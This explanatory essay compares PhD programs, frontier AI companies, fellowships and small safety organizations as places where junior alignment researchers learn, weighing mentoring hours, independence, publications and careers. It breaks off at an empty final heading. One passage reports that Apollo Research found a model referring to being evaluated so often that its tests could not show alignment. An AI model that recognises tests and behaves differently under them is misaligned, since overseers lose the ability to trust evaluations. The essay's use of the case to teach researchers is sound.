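# Where early-career alignment researchers develop best: PhD programs, large AI companies, fellowships and small safety organizations

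## What does a new alignment researcher have to learn, and where?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry behind this work to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. Some researchers change how developers train a model. Others test, monitor or inspect the model afterwards to find out whether the training worked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, notes that current work tends to concentrate on a system's behavior more than on its goals or values. Much of the work is experiments on existing models. There are fewer jobs in theory, where people prove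 theorems about systems that nobody has built yet, according to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The same teams also do much of the rest of technical AI safety, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, and "alignment research" covers that work too.

A newcomer can learn alignment research in a PhD program, on a research team at a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI), in a fellowship of a few months, or at a small safety organization. No study has compared the four directly, and most of the available figures come from the programs themselves. The comparison matters most for early-career researchers ("juniors"), meaning people in roughly their first five years of research who still need regular supervision.

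### The skills

Running experiments is a good place to start because the feedback comes fast. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind, sorts research skills by how quickly a beginner can find out whether an attempt worked, and advises learning the quick ones first. In one starter exercise for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, the learner gets a chatbot to write 32 happy and 32 sad prompts, runs them through a small language model, averages the model's internal activations for each set, and subtracts the sad average from the happy one. Adding the difference to the small model's activations while it writes should make its text happier, and the learner can check this by having a second model score the output. Nanda suggests two to four weeks of throwaway projects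 lasting one to five days each, then longer projects in sprints of a week or two.

New researchers need to learn rigor as well as speed. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan's 2024 defense of the PhD mainly gives the views of Adam Gleave, a co-founder of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. In the discussion below the essay, Gleave says a PhD drills three habits into people: comparing results against a baseline, repeating runs with several random seeds, and reporting confidence intervals. Gleave often finds these habits missing from the work of people in AI safety who have had neither a PhD nor close mentoring. This is one person's impression, but Gleave reads a good deal of such work.

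Writing papers is a separate skill that is easy to neglect. A researcher who writes only for colleagues and one web forum will not reach the wider machine learning field, whose members build most of the systems in question. Gleave and colleagues credit the academic pressure to publish with at least making students good at writing and defending conference papers.

"Research taste", the ability to tell in advance which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, takes longest to learn. Feedback from experiments is slow. Gleave and colleagues estimate that testing an idea can easily take six months, whereas an experienced mentor should have a sense of its promise right away. Over five years, a student might finish about ten projects but could get a mentor's verdict on some 250 ideas, at one a week. These verdicts are only forecasts, and good mentors disagree, so Gleave and colleagues advise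 students to practice predicting the judgments of many researchers besides their own advisor. Nanda also thinks taste develops much faster with a mentor, and advises beginners without one to leave it for later, because novices often become convinced of a research direction well before they can recognize a bad one.

Employers seem to find research taste the hardest skill to hire for. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 for MATS, a large AI safety fellowship based in Berkeley and London. He concluded that taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Many interviewees expected it to matter more as AI agents take over running routine experiments.

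A new researcher also has to learn to judge whether a result matters for safety, because a finding can be correct, new and publishable and still make no difference. For example, good behavior in tests may not show that a model is aligned if the model recognizes that it is being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that when the testing organization Apollo Research evaluated Claude 4.6, the model's output referred to being in an evaluation so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of alignment. A junior researcher has to learn to spot that sort of problem before spending half a year on the tests. Gleave and colleagues, though enthusiastic about PhDs, concede that a doctorate does very little to teach this unless other people in the department care about alignment.

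### Leads, contributors and three types of researcher

How much of each skill a researcher needs depends on their role. A research lead generates and filters research ideas and decides how to respond to results. A research contributor mainly carries out projects that others have chosen. According to 80,000 Hours, contributors to experimental work have to be very good at programming, while leads can get by with less programming skill but need stronger research taste and more theory. Gleave and colleagues estimate that becoming a lead typically takes around five years. A senior researcher can set a research direction and supervise others in it.

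MATS uses a finer division, which yams, Jones and colleagues set out in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) after 31 anonymous interviews with senior people in the field ("yams" is a pen name). It has three types:

- Connectors open new lines of work by linking theoretical arguments about AI risk to experiments that someone can run. Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris are among the examples. They mature slowly, through wide reading and long arguments with other researchers, and produce little along the way.
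- Iterators advance existing lines of work through fast cycles of experiment. Ethan Perez is the main example and Nanda another. They get better by running a great many experiments while following the field's debates, and even inexperienced ones can be useful to a team.
- Amplifiers know enough research to be useful at it but contribute most by managing people and projects. MATS describes its own research managers, who guide and coordinate its fellows, in these terms. Amplifiers learn on the job, often outside AI safety.

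Leads come from among the connectors and the more experienced iterators. Most juniors who find work start as iterators, because that is what employers asked for in 2024. Organizations with fewer than ten staff had little use for another connector, because the founder usually was one, and those with ten to thirty mostly wanted amplifiers. Demand may be shifting, since most of the technical organizations in MATS's later interviews expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. MATS, which trains people for these same employers, summarized both rounds of interviews without publishing counts, so they are better evidence of what employers say they want than of who ends up doing good research.

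### The four settings

A PhD takes the longest of the four. Computer scientists who received a US doctorate in 2024 had taken a median of 5.7 years from starting the program, according to official statistics in NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. That figure excludes students who quit. Pay is low and varies a lot. Stanford's *For Directors of Graduate Admissions* puts the minimum for a graduate assistant at $58,460 a year in 2026–27, while Georgia Tech's *Planning Proposal Budgets* gives $37,500 as the amount grant applicants in its College of Sciences should budget. A professor supervises the student, often with help from postdocs and older students. To finish, the student must submit a dissertation with an original contribution, which in machine learning is usually several papers combined.

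A job on a research team at a frontier AI company has no set end date. It pays by far the most, although there are few good public figures. 80,000 Hours cites a median of $222,000 for Bay Area software engineers in 2020 and suspects that safety researchers at the top companies earn more. The supervisor is a manager who may oversee many other people. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, spoke of 10 to 20 per manager at OpenAI in a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. The company expects progress on its own agenda. The type of job also matters, because MATS found that companies separate research from implementation, the work of building safety methods into products, and fill implementation jobs largely with their existing engineers.

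A fellowship is a funded research placement of about three to six months under a mentor. The MATS cohort that starts in January 2027 will run for 12 weeks and pay $6,400 a month on top of housing, meals and travel. Each fellow has a research manager and a mentor from a company or safety organization, and can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months. Anthropic advertises a four-month program that pays $3,850 a week, or about $65,000 in all. Anthropic says that mentors pitch projects, and that fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor, aiming for a public output such as a paper.

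Small safety organizations, such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, are nonprofits and startups that work mainly on AI safety and usually have fewer than about 100 people. Jobs there are open-ended too, and 80,000 Hours says that even small nonprofits pay competitive wages. The supervisor may well be the founder, and the junior researcher works on the founder's agenda by producing papers, tests for dangerous capabilities or software. Gleave and colleagues caution that many of the staff are fairly junior themselves and may not make good mentors.

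Independent research, funded by a grant or savings, is best treated as a fallback for people who get into none of these. Independent researchers escape the incentives of companies and universities, but by default nobody supervises them, and they have to develop each idea a long way before they can tell whether it was any good.

People often pass through several settings, sometimes at once. About 15% of MATS fellows already have a PhD and 20% have no bachelor's degree, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution, and the fellows' median age is 27. Anthropic's first call for fellows was open to people who were also taking courses, provided they could work 40 hours a week. Nanda told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that PhD students should treat the degree as a place to gain skills and leave if something better comes up. MATS launched a hybrid in August 2026, a Residency that includes a two-year staff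 post for capable researchers who would rather not do a PhD or postdoc. This overlap makes it hard to tell which setting deserves credit, since someone who takes a fellowship during a PhD and then joins an AI company will appear as a success in the records of both the university and the fellowship.

### How to compare them

Four measures allow a rough comparison: mentoring, independence, publications and later career.

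Mentoring here means the amount of senior attention each junior gets, also called mentorship density. Juniors per mentor is easier to measure, but hours of attention per junior each week is a better measure, since a mentor with three juniors may see them every day or once a month.

Research independence is the freedom to choose the question, the method and whether to publish. A junior researcher can have one of these without the others. An Anthropic fellow, for example, picks from questions that mentors have proposed but can expect to publish the results.

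Programs count publications differently, which makes them a less objective measure than they seem. Anthropic gives the share of its fellows who have published work from the fellowship, whereas MATS gives a total number of papers. Neither figure can be converted into the other, because a paper by four fellows is one paper but gives four people a publication. Anthropic's figure also doesn't show how many fellows met the goal in its first call, which was for every fellow to be first or joint first author of a paper. Publication records depend on how much time people had and whether they had to find their own idea. A fellow who publishes within four months may have started from an idea supplied by a mentor, while a PhD student may have spent the first year looking for one.

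Later career covers whether people still work on safety some years on, and whether they lead research or contribute to it. These outcomes are hard to interpret mainly because of selection effects, which are differences in outcomes that come from whom a program admits rather than what it teaches. For instance, MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Measuring the program's effect on them would require knowing the counterfactual, or what would have happened to the same people without it.

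Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people, and 80 of them later work in safety. It also turns away 100 equally strong applicants because it has no more places, and 60 of them later work in safety too. The rejected group provides the best available guess at how many of the admitted group would have worked in safety without the fellowship, so the fellowship's estimated effect is 20 percentage points rather than 80.

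Even the estimate of 20 depends on the two groups being equally strong. If the admitted people were stronger, and 70 of them would have gone into safety anyway, the effect shrinks to 10. And if some rejected applicants went to a different fellowship, the comparison shows the gain over an applicant's next-best option, which is useful to applicants but less useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for fellowships at all.

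The people who run and defend these programs are fairly open about the role of selection. In the 2024 MATS report, yams and colleagues write that with a research phase that then lasted only ten weeks, "identification does a lot of the heavy lifting". They say that picking applicants who are 90 percent of the way there is more reliable than training even a fast learner from scratch. Most of the people Gleave has seen work under flawed PhD advisors turned out to be fine researchers, but Gleave says PhD admissions may deserve much of the credit.

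Even if a fellowship improves people's careers, it may not improve their skills. The employers MATS interviewed in 2025 relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a colleague they trusted. So a fellow who learned nothing in three months but impressed a well-known mentor would still leave with better job prospects.

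## How much mentoring does a beginner get, and how much difference does it make?

A mentor saves a beginner time mainly by recognizing weak ideas before anyone tests them. Gleave and colleagues estimate that a PhD student might get 250 of these judgments in the time it takes to finish ten projects. Mentors also explain their reasons, whereas a failed experiment often leaves the cause unclear. Gleave expects good students to eventually disagree with their advisor about many ideas, and takes this as a sign that they are becoming research leads.

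The argument depends on how often the mentor is right. Suppose half of a student's ideas are good, and finishing a project always shows whether its idea was one of them. Ten projects then give ten reliable answers. If the mentor is right 70% of the time, 250 verdicts carry about as much information as 30 reliable answers, by the standard measure from information theory. If the mentor is right only 60% of the time, they carry about as much as seven, and the student would learn more from the ten projects. A mentor therefore needs to be clearly better than chance, but not brilliant. However, this calculation overstates the value of mentors because it treats their mistakes as random. A mentor who is wrong about a whole research direction will be wrong in the same way every week, and the student may well pick up the mistake.

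Mentors matter less where experiments are quick. Gleave and colleagues think that in fields like mechanistic interpretability, working without a mentor may slow feedback only modestly. Not having a mentor is a much bigger disadvantage when a project takes months to build or no experiment can settle the question.

Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, though a few exceptionally quick learners can manage with less. Comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough. This is one researcher's judgment, and nobody seems to have tested where the threshold lies, but it gives a rough yardstick of 25 hours a year.

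### Juniors per mentor

The best data on mentoring ratios come from fellowships. MATS had 60 fellows and 15 mentors in summer 2023, or four fellows per mentor, according to the program's own review (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023). The following winter it had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, or about three fellows per mentor. The program has since grown, with about 120 offers for summer 2026 (MATS, 2026), so the ratio may have changed.

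These averages understate how many others the typical fellow shares a mentor with. MATS gives some mentors more places than others, and Rocket and colleagues discuss cases ranging from a new mentor with one fellow to an experienced mentor taking on an eighth fellow. A program with those two mentors would average 4.5 fellows per mentor, but eight of its nine fellows would share the same mentor.

The only figures for the AI companies are second-hand. One is for the OpenAI managers with 10 to 20 reports. Another comes from Kidd, who told The Cognitive Revolution that he believed one person in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. He also said the team was tripling in size every year. If so, at least two thirds of its members at any time have been there for less than a year. Some of them will be experienced researchers, but even they need someone to explain how the team works, which leaves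 less time for mentoring juniors.

There don't seem to be any published mentoring ratios for small safety organizations. A founder with four employees can see each of them often, but growth makes this harder, and Kidd said that the nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling every year. He also said that organizations with 10 to 30 staff badly want amplifiers because good people managers with enough research experience are very hard to find. This suggests that staff at organizations of this size often get little supervision.

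Good figures for computer science PhDs are also missing, both on students per advisor and on how often they meet. The closest substitute comes from economics. In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2025) linked PhD graduates of eight elite US universities to their advisors. Among 2,499 advisors of students who graduated between 1989 and 2023, the busiest 10% accounted for about half of all advising relationships, while about a quarter of advisors had only one student. If machine learning departments are similar, a student who joins a well-known professor's group should expect to share that advisor with many other students, whatever the department's average.

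### From ratios to hours

A ratio is a poor guide to how many hours of mentoring a fellow gets, because many mentors have other jobs. Rocket and colleagues write that MATS mentors often had only one or two hours a week to discuss the technical side of fellows' research. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow reported communicating with their mentor for two hours a week and the average was three, so a few fellows got far more time than the rest.

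Mentors also use the time differently. In summer 2023, about half of the fellows said their mentor discussed only a project's high-level questions, and the other half had mentors who also discussed implementation details. Mentors who gave more time were not especially likely to discuss those details. So a fellow who needs help with code and one who needs help choosing a question could have very different experiences with the same number of hours.

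Juniors also learn from people other than their mentors. In summer 2023, MATS employed five coaches to help fellows with research planning, productivity and careers. Of the 60 fellows, 49 used the coaches, for an average of 3.4 hours each over the eight-week research phase, although ten fellows used half of the total time. MATS hired coaches partly because mentors help decide who gets an extension, so fellows may hide problems from their mentors. The same is presumably true of managers who write performance reviews and advisors who write reference letters. MATS later replaced the coaches with research managers, who check in with fellows about their research and can tell a mentor when a project is stuck.

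In a PhD, much of the daily teaching comes from other members of the lab. Gleave and colleagues describe well-run labs as something like an apprenticeship, in which new students work closely with older students or postdocs before working more independently. They advise beginners to get frequent, detailed feedback on their experiments from a postdoc, a senior student or a junior professor with plenty of time. A famous advisor who is rarely available may be a real problem unless the lab is full of capable people.

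The table below gives rough hours with the main mentor, assuming 48 working weeks a year. Only the fellowship figure is based on a survey. The company figure assumes a manager with 15 reports who spends seven and a half hours a week on individual meetings. The figures for PhDs and small organizations are guesses at a normal arrangement.

| Setting | Hours per week | First 12 weeks | Whole stay |
|---|---|---|---|
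| PhD program | 1 | 12 | 240 (five years) |
| Large AI company | 0.5 | 6 | 120 (five years) |
| Fellowship | 2 | 24 | 24 (12 weeks) |
| Small safety organization | 1 | 12 | 240 (five years) |

On these assumptions, a fellow gets as much mentoring in three months as a PhD student gets in six, but only a tenth of the PhD student's total. A fellow who gets a six-month extension with an hour of mentoring a week would reach about 50 hours. The PhD total also depends heavily on the advisor. A student whose advisor offers only Gleave's minimum gets 120 hours over five years, the same as the company researcher.

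The totals make fellowships look worse than they are, since fellows find other mentors wherever they go next. Someone who does a fellowship and then a PhD gets more mentoring than someone who does only the PhD. The totals may also overstate research mentoring at companies, because meetings with a manager often cover deadlines, priorities and pay too.

Staying in one place longer also matters because it typically takes about six months to find out whether a mentor's judgment of a project was right. A fellow can hear a dozen such judgments in 12 weeks but will rarely see how the longer projects turn out. Over several years, a student can compare the mentor's predictions with the results and learn which instincts to trust.

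### Does a better mentor make a better researcher?

In summer 2023, 61% of MATS fellows said that at least half of the program's value came from their mentor. But fellows can't observe how they would have developed with someone else. The records of famous scientists' students don't isolate the effect of mentoring either, because strong students and strong mentors seek each other out. To measure that effect, researchers need a case where students' mentors changed for reasons unrelated to the students.

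Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the Nazi dismissal of professors as a natural experiment. In April 1933 the government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934 German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors, or 18%. Göttingen, one of the two leading departments, lost 10 of 17, while many other departments lost nobody. The dismissed professors were younger than those who stayed and had produced nearly half of the field's publications when weighted by citations. Most emigrated quickly, so they could hardly keep supervising their students unofficially.

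Waldinger followed 690 people who received mathematics PhDs from German universities between 1923 and 1938. The study compares how students' outcomes changed in departments that lost professors with how they changed in departments that did not, which removes any fixed advantage that Göttingen or Berlin had to begin with. An increase of one standard deviation in the average quality of a department's professors, measured by citations to their work, had these effects:

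- The chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal rose by 13 percentage points. Across the whole sample, 24% of students did so.
- The chance of becoming a full professor rose by 10 points, compared with 19% across the sample.
- The chance of ever being cited in a mathematics journal rose by 16 points, compared with 30% across the sample.

These are large effects, and they are the strongest evidence available that the quality of senior researchers changes what becomes of their students. The main worry is that the disruption of losing a professor halfway through a dissertation could explain them. However, Inside Higher Ed reported that the students of highly cited professors suffered most, and disruption alone should have hurt the students of obscure professors about as much. Waldinger also told the publication that the rise in the number of students per professor did not explain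 the damage. He could separate the effect of faculty quality from that of student-professor ratios because some departments lost professors who were weaker than their colleagues, which raised the average quality of the remaining faculty while reducing their number.

It is harder to tell what the students lost, because a leading mathematician can teach a student which problems are worth attempting and also write a persuasive letter of recommendation, and the study measures the combined effect. The study also measures the quality of a whole department, not the attention one professor gave one student.

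Established researchers seem to depend much less on the people around them. Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, uses the same dismissals and finds that the quality of professors' departments did not affect their productivity, although the quality of their coauthors did. The abstract's explanation is that young researchers don't yet have a professional network outside their university. If that is right, the choice of workplace matters more for junior researchers than for senior ones.

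### Studies that match similar people

Other researchers have tried to account for selection by comparing people with similar records. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, assembled data on 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They put mentors into small groups matched on 11 attributes, including field, citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. They reasoned that students who graduated before the prize could not have chosen that mentor because of it, so the students within a group should have been about equally talented.

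The students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes themselves. Statistical adjustments, including for the student's own citations and number of coauthors, lowered that ratio to 2.1 and the ratio for election to the US National Academy of Sciences from 4.4 to 1.4. The adjustments may lower the ratios too much, because a good mentor might have raised the student's citations, and adjusting for citations would then remove part of the mentor's effect.

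The assumption of equal talent has some support, since the two sets of students got first jobs at universities of almost identical rank. The future prizewinners' students even started out behind, averaging 28 citations a year to the others' 37, and overtook them only about ten years after graduating. Ma and colleagues interpret this as late blooming. Alternatively, mentors who won prizes may have nominated former students for prizes, which would help the students' careers without making them better researchers. The ratios are much the same for students who graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize, but this does not rule out the effect of nominations, since many of those students may have won their own prizes after their mentor did.

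A student may also know things about a professor that the professor's publication record does not yet show, and matching on the record cannot correct for this. Records can be poor guides to applicants too. When MATS analyzed its own admissions, the features of applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Some of the unexplained variation is noise in the ratings, but two people who look the same on paper can still differ a great deal, and mentors who talk to both may notice.

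*Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers* (Li, Aste and colleagues, 2019) covers 22,601 researchers in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics. It looks at a much smaller amount of senior attention, at least one paper in the first three years of a career with a scientist among the top 5% most cited in the field. Among juniors who were not in the top tenth of their peers for early citations, number of papers or institutional prestige, 27.2% of those with such a coauthor were themselves in the top 5% in their twentieth year, compared with 15.7% of those without one. For juniors who were in the top tenth on all three measures, having such a coauthor made no difference.

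Li and colleagues then paired juniors with similar early records, one with a top coauthor and one without. In physics, those with a top coauthor averaged 343 citations for the papers they wrote in years four to twenty of their careers, compared with 249 for the others. They also went on to work with more top scientists, so part of the benefit probably came from access to people. Li and colleagues think the collaboration itself is the most plausible cause, but acknowledge that top scientists may simply attract the best students. Their sample also excludes everyone whose career ended within 20 years, so it can't show whether a top coauthor helps people stay in research.

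A junior researcher's first mentor may not be the most important one. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained as both graduate students and postdocs, and found that the postdoctoral mentor mattered more for later success than the graduate mentor. This is only a correlation, and postdoctoral mentors can choose among people who already have a research record. But it's a reason not to dismiss someone who had a mediocre PhD advisor.

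### The case for selection

Angrist and Diederichs are the most skeptical, and they test for selection in a way the matching studies do not. When they compare individual students in their data on about 8,000 economics PhDs, their results match those of other studies. Students whose advisors had published one more paper in the previous five years published 0.12 more papers in the six years after graduating, or about 7% more. An advisor's record with past students was a better predictor. When an advisor's past students had published one more paper on average, a new student published 0.43 more, or 25%.

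Angrist and Diederichs then compare whole universities over time. Suppose Princeton hires several prolific advisors and all the best students already there switch to them. The new advisors' students will do very well, but the average for all Princeton students will rise only if the advisors make some students better. In these averages, most of the apparent benefits of successful advisors become much weaker. The evidence for a real effect is strongest for advisors' own research output. An advisor's reputation for producing successful students may therefore mostly reflect how strong those students already were.

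This result and Waldinger's may both be right, because the two studies deal with very different changes. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians within two years. All eight economics programs had excellent professors throughout, and the differences came from ordinary hiring and departures. A good mentor could easily be much better than a poor one, while a star is only slightly better than a good one. With only eight universities to compare, the averages could also miss a moderate effect.

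The large gap is probably more relevant to alignment. A junior researcher at a young organization with no experienced researchers is more like a student in Göttingen in 1934 than a Princeton student who got their second choice of advisor.

### Does it hurt to share a mentor?

None of these studies recorded how many hours a mentor spent with each student. The closest measure is the number of students, and the results on that conflict.

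In Ma and colleagues' models, students did worse when their mentor had more students. Angrist and Diederichs found instead that students who had one of the busiest 10% of economics advisors published substantially more than other students. When they accounted for the advisors' own publications and their past students' success, the average number of students per advisor made almost no difference, but students with one of the very busiest advisors still published more. Larger programs produced proportionally more research, with no sign that students suffered from having more classmates. But good mentors attract more students, which could hide some harm from sharing them. Students who share an excellent advisor might do as well as those who have an average advisor to themselves, but they might have done better still with more of the excellent advisor's time.

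*Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022) reports that, on average, people trained in small research groups went on to train more students and received more citations a year than people trained in large groups. But among those who stayed in academia long enough to train at least one student, the people from large groups did better. One explanation is that large groups offer better resources and contacts to those who can get hold of them. Another is that large groups lose more of their weaker or less well-supported members, so judging a group by its successful alumni would make it look good even if it had taught them nothing extra.

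For an applicant, it seems safer to choose based on the quality of the mentor than on the ratio of mentees to mentors, as long as some minimum of contact is assured. The evidence that quality matters includes Waldinger's natural experiment, while the evidence on group size is correlational and mixed. Gleave and colleagues suggest visiting a prospective advisor's lab and asking current students how good a mentor the advisor is. Asking those students how often they meet with the advisor, and who helps them when the advisor is away, would give a better estimate of mentoring hours than any published ratio.

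### How far this carries over to machine learning

These results come from academic science, mostly from fields where people train for years. The German mathematicians spent about three years on a dissertation after four or five years of courses. Their work most resembles theoretical alignment research, where a student also has few experiments to learn from. In experimental machine learning, people often work in teams and can learn from failures within days, so a single mentor may have less effect.

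The measures of success are a worse fit, because citations, prizes and professorships show that other scientists valued the work, but not whether it would make an AI system safer. The effects in Ma and colleagues' data also took about ten years to appear, which is a long time for anyone who expects AI to change quickly.

Li and colleagues' result most closely matches a fellowship because it concerns a brief collaboration with a senior person. If it holds in machine learning, juniors without a prestigious university or an early record would gain the most from a fellowship, and much of the gain would come from later access to other good researchers. Fellows who already have strong records might gain little. But many of the collaborations in that study probably involved a PhD supervisor and years of contact, so a single early paper may reflect much more mentoring than a fellow gets in 12 weeks.

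Fellowships could learn more about the effect of mentoring than existing studies have shown. Ma and colleagues consider random assignment of students to mentors impossible because it might harm the students' careers. A fellowship could avoid most of that harm by using a lottery only when two mentors both want the same fellow and the fellow would be happy with either. It could also use a lottery to offer some fellows an extra hour a week with a mentor, then compare their work with that of the other fellows a year or two later. With about 120 fellows per cohort, MATS might need several cohorts to detect a moderate effect.

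## What does a PhD offer a future alignment researcher?

A PhD student spends several years proposing research ideas and finding out which ones work. Research leads need the same skill, so Gleave and colleagues recommend a PhD as the default for people who want that role. They don't recommend it for most other roles. Someone who wants to be an excellent research contributor will more quickly learn to build and run experiments as an engineer on a strong team, and a PhD has limited use in communications, project management or operations.

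### The case for a PhD

Gleave and colleagues think the alternatives to a PhD leave out part of a researcher's training. A contributor at a company or nonprofit usually works on an agenda that someone else has set, and can become very good at running experiments without getting practice at choosing them. Independent researchers choose their own experiments but have nobody to correct them. A PhD student with a good advisor can choose experiments and get criticism, and has three to five years of funding, which Gleave and colleagues think is long enough to try two or more risky agendas.

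Advisors also have a reason to help their students, because their own reputations depend partly on how those students turn out. An advisor gains when a student publishes a well-regarded first-author paper or gets a top research job. But an advisor who needs papers for the next grant may prefer a safe project to one that would teach the student more.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that new students start on someone else's project, even one unrelated to safety, while keeping a list of their own ideas and writing up the best in a page or two. After a year or two, students should move to their own projects, and later try to build an agenda that connects them. Working as a research engineer for a year or two before the PhD can replace much of the first stage if the job leads to publications and a strong reference. The drawback is that a PhD stipend feels much smaller after an engineer's salary.

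One commenter on the essay, who has a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, doubts that students get much practice at choosing research, and estimates that they usually spend less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programs. Over five years of 40-hour weeks, 1% is about 96 hours. The 240 hours that a student might spend with an advisor is 2.5%. Even by the higher figure, students spend nearly all their time carrying out research. The advantage over a contributor's job therefore depends on a fairly small number of hours, and an inattentive advisor could easily reduce them to almost none.

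Gleave also says that PhDs have a better track record than most alternatives, and that most research leads at AI companies seem to have one. But other commenters recall that Google DeepMind used to require a PhD for its research scientists, though not for its research engineers. Such a rule would fill senior research roles with PhD holders even if the degree taught them nothing. Nobody seems to have compared people who did a PhD in machine learning with equally strong people who turned one down.

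### Feedback, compute and distance from the companies

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* makes the opposite case. It is by someone who quit a technical AI safety PhD in Germany and is less confident that the arguments apply elsewhere. One complaint is that feedback is slow. Projects take months or years, and students find out only long afterwards whether a journal or conference will publish the work and whether anyone will use it. In the meantime they may get one meeting a week with a supervisor who isn't an expert in their area.

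Weekly meetings are enough for a supervisor to judge a student's ideas regularly, so the disagreement is about how good those judgments are. If the supervisor knows little about alignment, their judgments could easily be barely better than chance, and an alignment student would then learn more from finishing projects. The former student accepts that having a great mentor matters more than the setting, and also lists developing research taste as a good reason to do a PhD, since students can have ideas, watch them fail and try again.

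Another complaint is that university researchers lack computing power and can't afford to train frontier models. They also can't inspect the internals of the most advanced closed models or access many unreleased ones. The former student called this "a medium-sized deal". Academics can test ideas on models with around 7 billion parameters, and can often afford to run or lightly fine-tune larger ones. Mechanistic interpretability, benchmarks, theory and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) need less computing power than most other work.

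Even so, someone with a larger budget has to like the result enough to repeat it at scale. The former student also regularly dropped ideas because the experiments would have needed too much compute, and abandoned ideas don't show up in anyone's publication record. Limited compute probably harms a beginner's training less than it harms the research, because small experiments finish sooner and a beginner needs many attempts. But a student will struggle to study a problem that appears only in the most capable models.

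Students are also far from the people who might use their results. Company researchers hear about safety problems as they come up and know what evidence would convince decision-makers. According to the former student, academics often invent a problem, convince themselves that it is important and spend years on it, and most of their papers never affect anything outside academia. The essay replies that fundamental research is supposed to provide building blocks for later work, so nobody should expect companies to adopt it right away. Gleave and colleagues suggest interning on a company's safety team, going to safety conferences and spending time at an AI safety hub. An internship should help students learn which problems matter, but it won't give them much influence over what the company does after they leave.

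*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* also makes a counterfactual argument for doing one. A safety organization that loses one applicant will usually hire someone else who cares about safety. But a university might have given the same PhD place to someone with no interest in safety, so a safety-minded student who takes it may add a researcher to the field. The argument holds only if the student does safety research, during the PhD or afterwards.

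### Do PhD programs teach bad methods?

Another commenter on Gleave's essay thinks it misses the most important objection, which is that many programs teach students to do research badly. The commenter says some students learn poor methods of inference, write to sound smart instead of to be understood, and fight over who owns an idea, and some face incentives to commit fraud. The commenter thinks almost any other job prepares people better for research than a PhD under an advisor who doesn't do clear and honest work.

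Gleave agrees that such labs exist and that students should avoid them "at all costs", but disagrees that almost any other job would be better. Students learn from classes, lab mates, postdocs and peer review as well as from their advisor, and they don't need a stellar advisor to learn to use baselines and repeat runs.

Neither of them offers numbers, and both could be right, since a student can put confidence intervals on every result and still learn to leave out failed experiments. Gleave suggests reading a prospective advisor's papers closely before accepting an offer. It might also help to ask the advisor's students what happened the last time someone in the lab couldn't reproduce a result.

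### Mental health

Surveys of PhD students often find high rates of depression, but most collect data from students only once and have no suitable comparison group. Two Swedish studies avoid both problems by following people's medical records over time.

*PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,407 Swedish-born students who began a PhD between 2009 and 2011 with master's graduates who didn't go on to one. It tracked both groups from four years before the PhD students started to four years after. In a given year, 6.7% of the PhD students had a diagnosis of depression or a prescription for it, compared with 5.6% of the master's graduates. The two groups had similar trends beforehand, and the whole gap opened up during the PhD. This suggests that doctoral study causes the extra depression, rather than PhD programs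 simply attracting people already prone to it.

The gap is about 11 additional people per 1,000 each year, much less than earlier surveys might suggest. A pooled analysis of those surveys estimated that 24% of PhD students had significant symptoms of depression. Medical records miss people who never seek treatment, so Keloharju and colleagues adjusted their own figure to make it comparable, and still got only 10.4%.

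*The impact of PhD studies on mental health* (Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, 2025) examines prescriptions for psychiatric medication among all PhD students in Sweden. Medication use rose throughout the PhD and by the fifth year was 40% above its earlier level, then fell notably once most students had graduated. The rise appeared in most disciplines other than medicine and health. The 40% increase is compatible with the gap of 1.1 percentage points, because that gap is itself an increase of about a fifth and its average includes the early years of the PhD, when medication use was still climbing.

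The effect could well be larger in the United States, where many PhD students have less protection than in Sweden. Swedish PhD students are employees, with paid parental leave and the right to change supervisors if there is a conflict. But both studies compare PhD students with master's graduates in general, most of whom don't do research. Gleave and colleagues suspect that mental health is about as bad among independent researchers and at some alignment nonprofits. Gleave thinks much of the strain comes from trying to create something new with little feedback, which any future research lead has to go through. The improvement after graduation doesn't show whether the PhD or research itself causes the strain, because many graduates also leave research. Bergvall's team hopes to study the causes next, as Oscarsson reports in *Sharp increase in psychiatric medication among PhD students*.

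### Who finishes, and where they go

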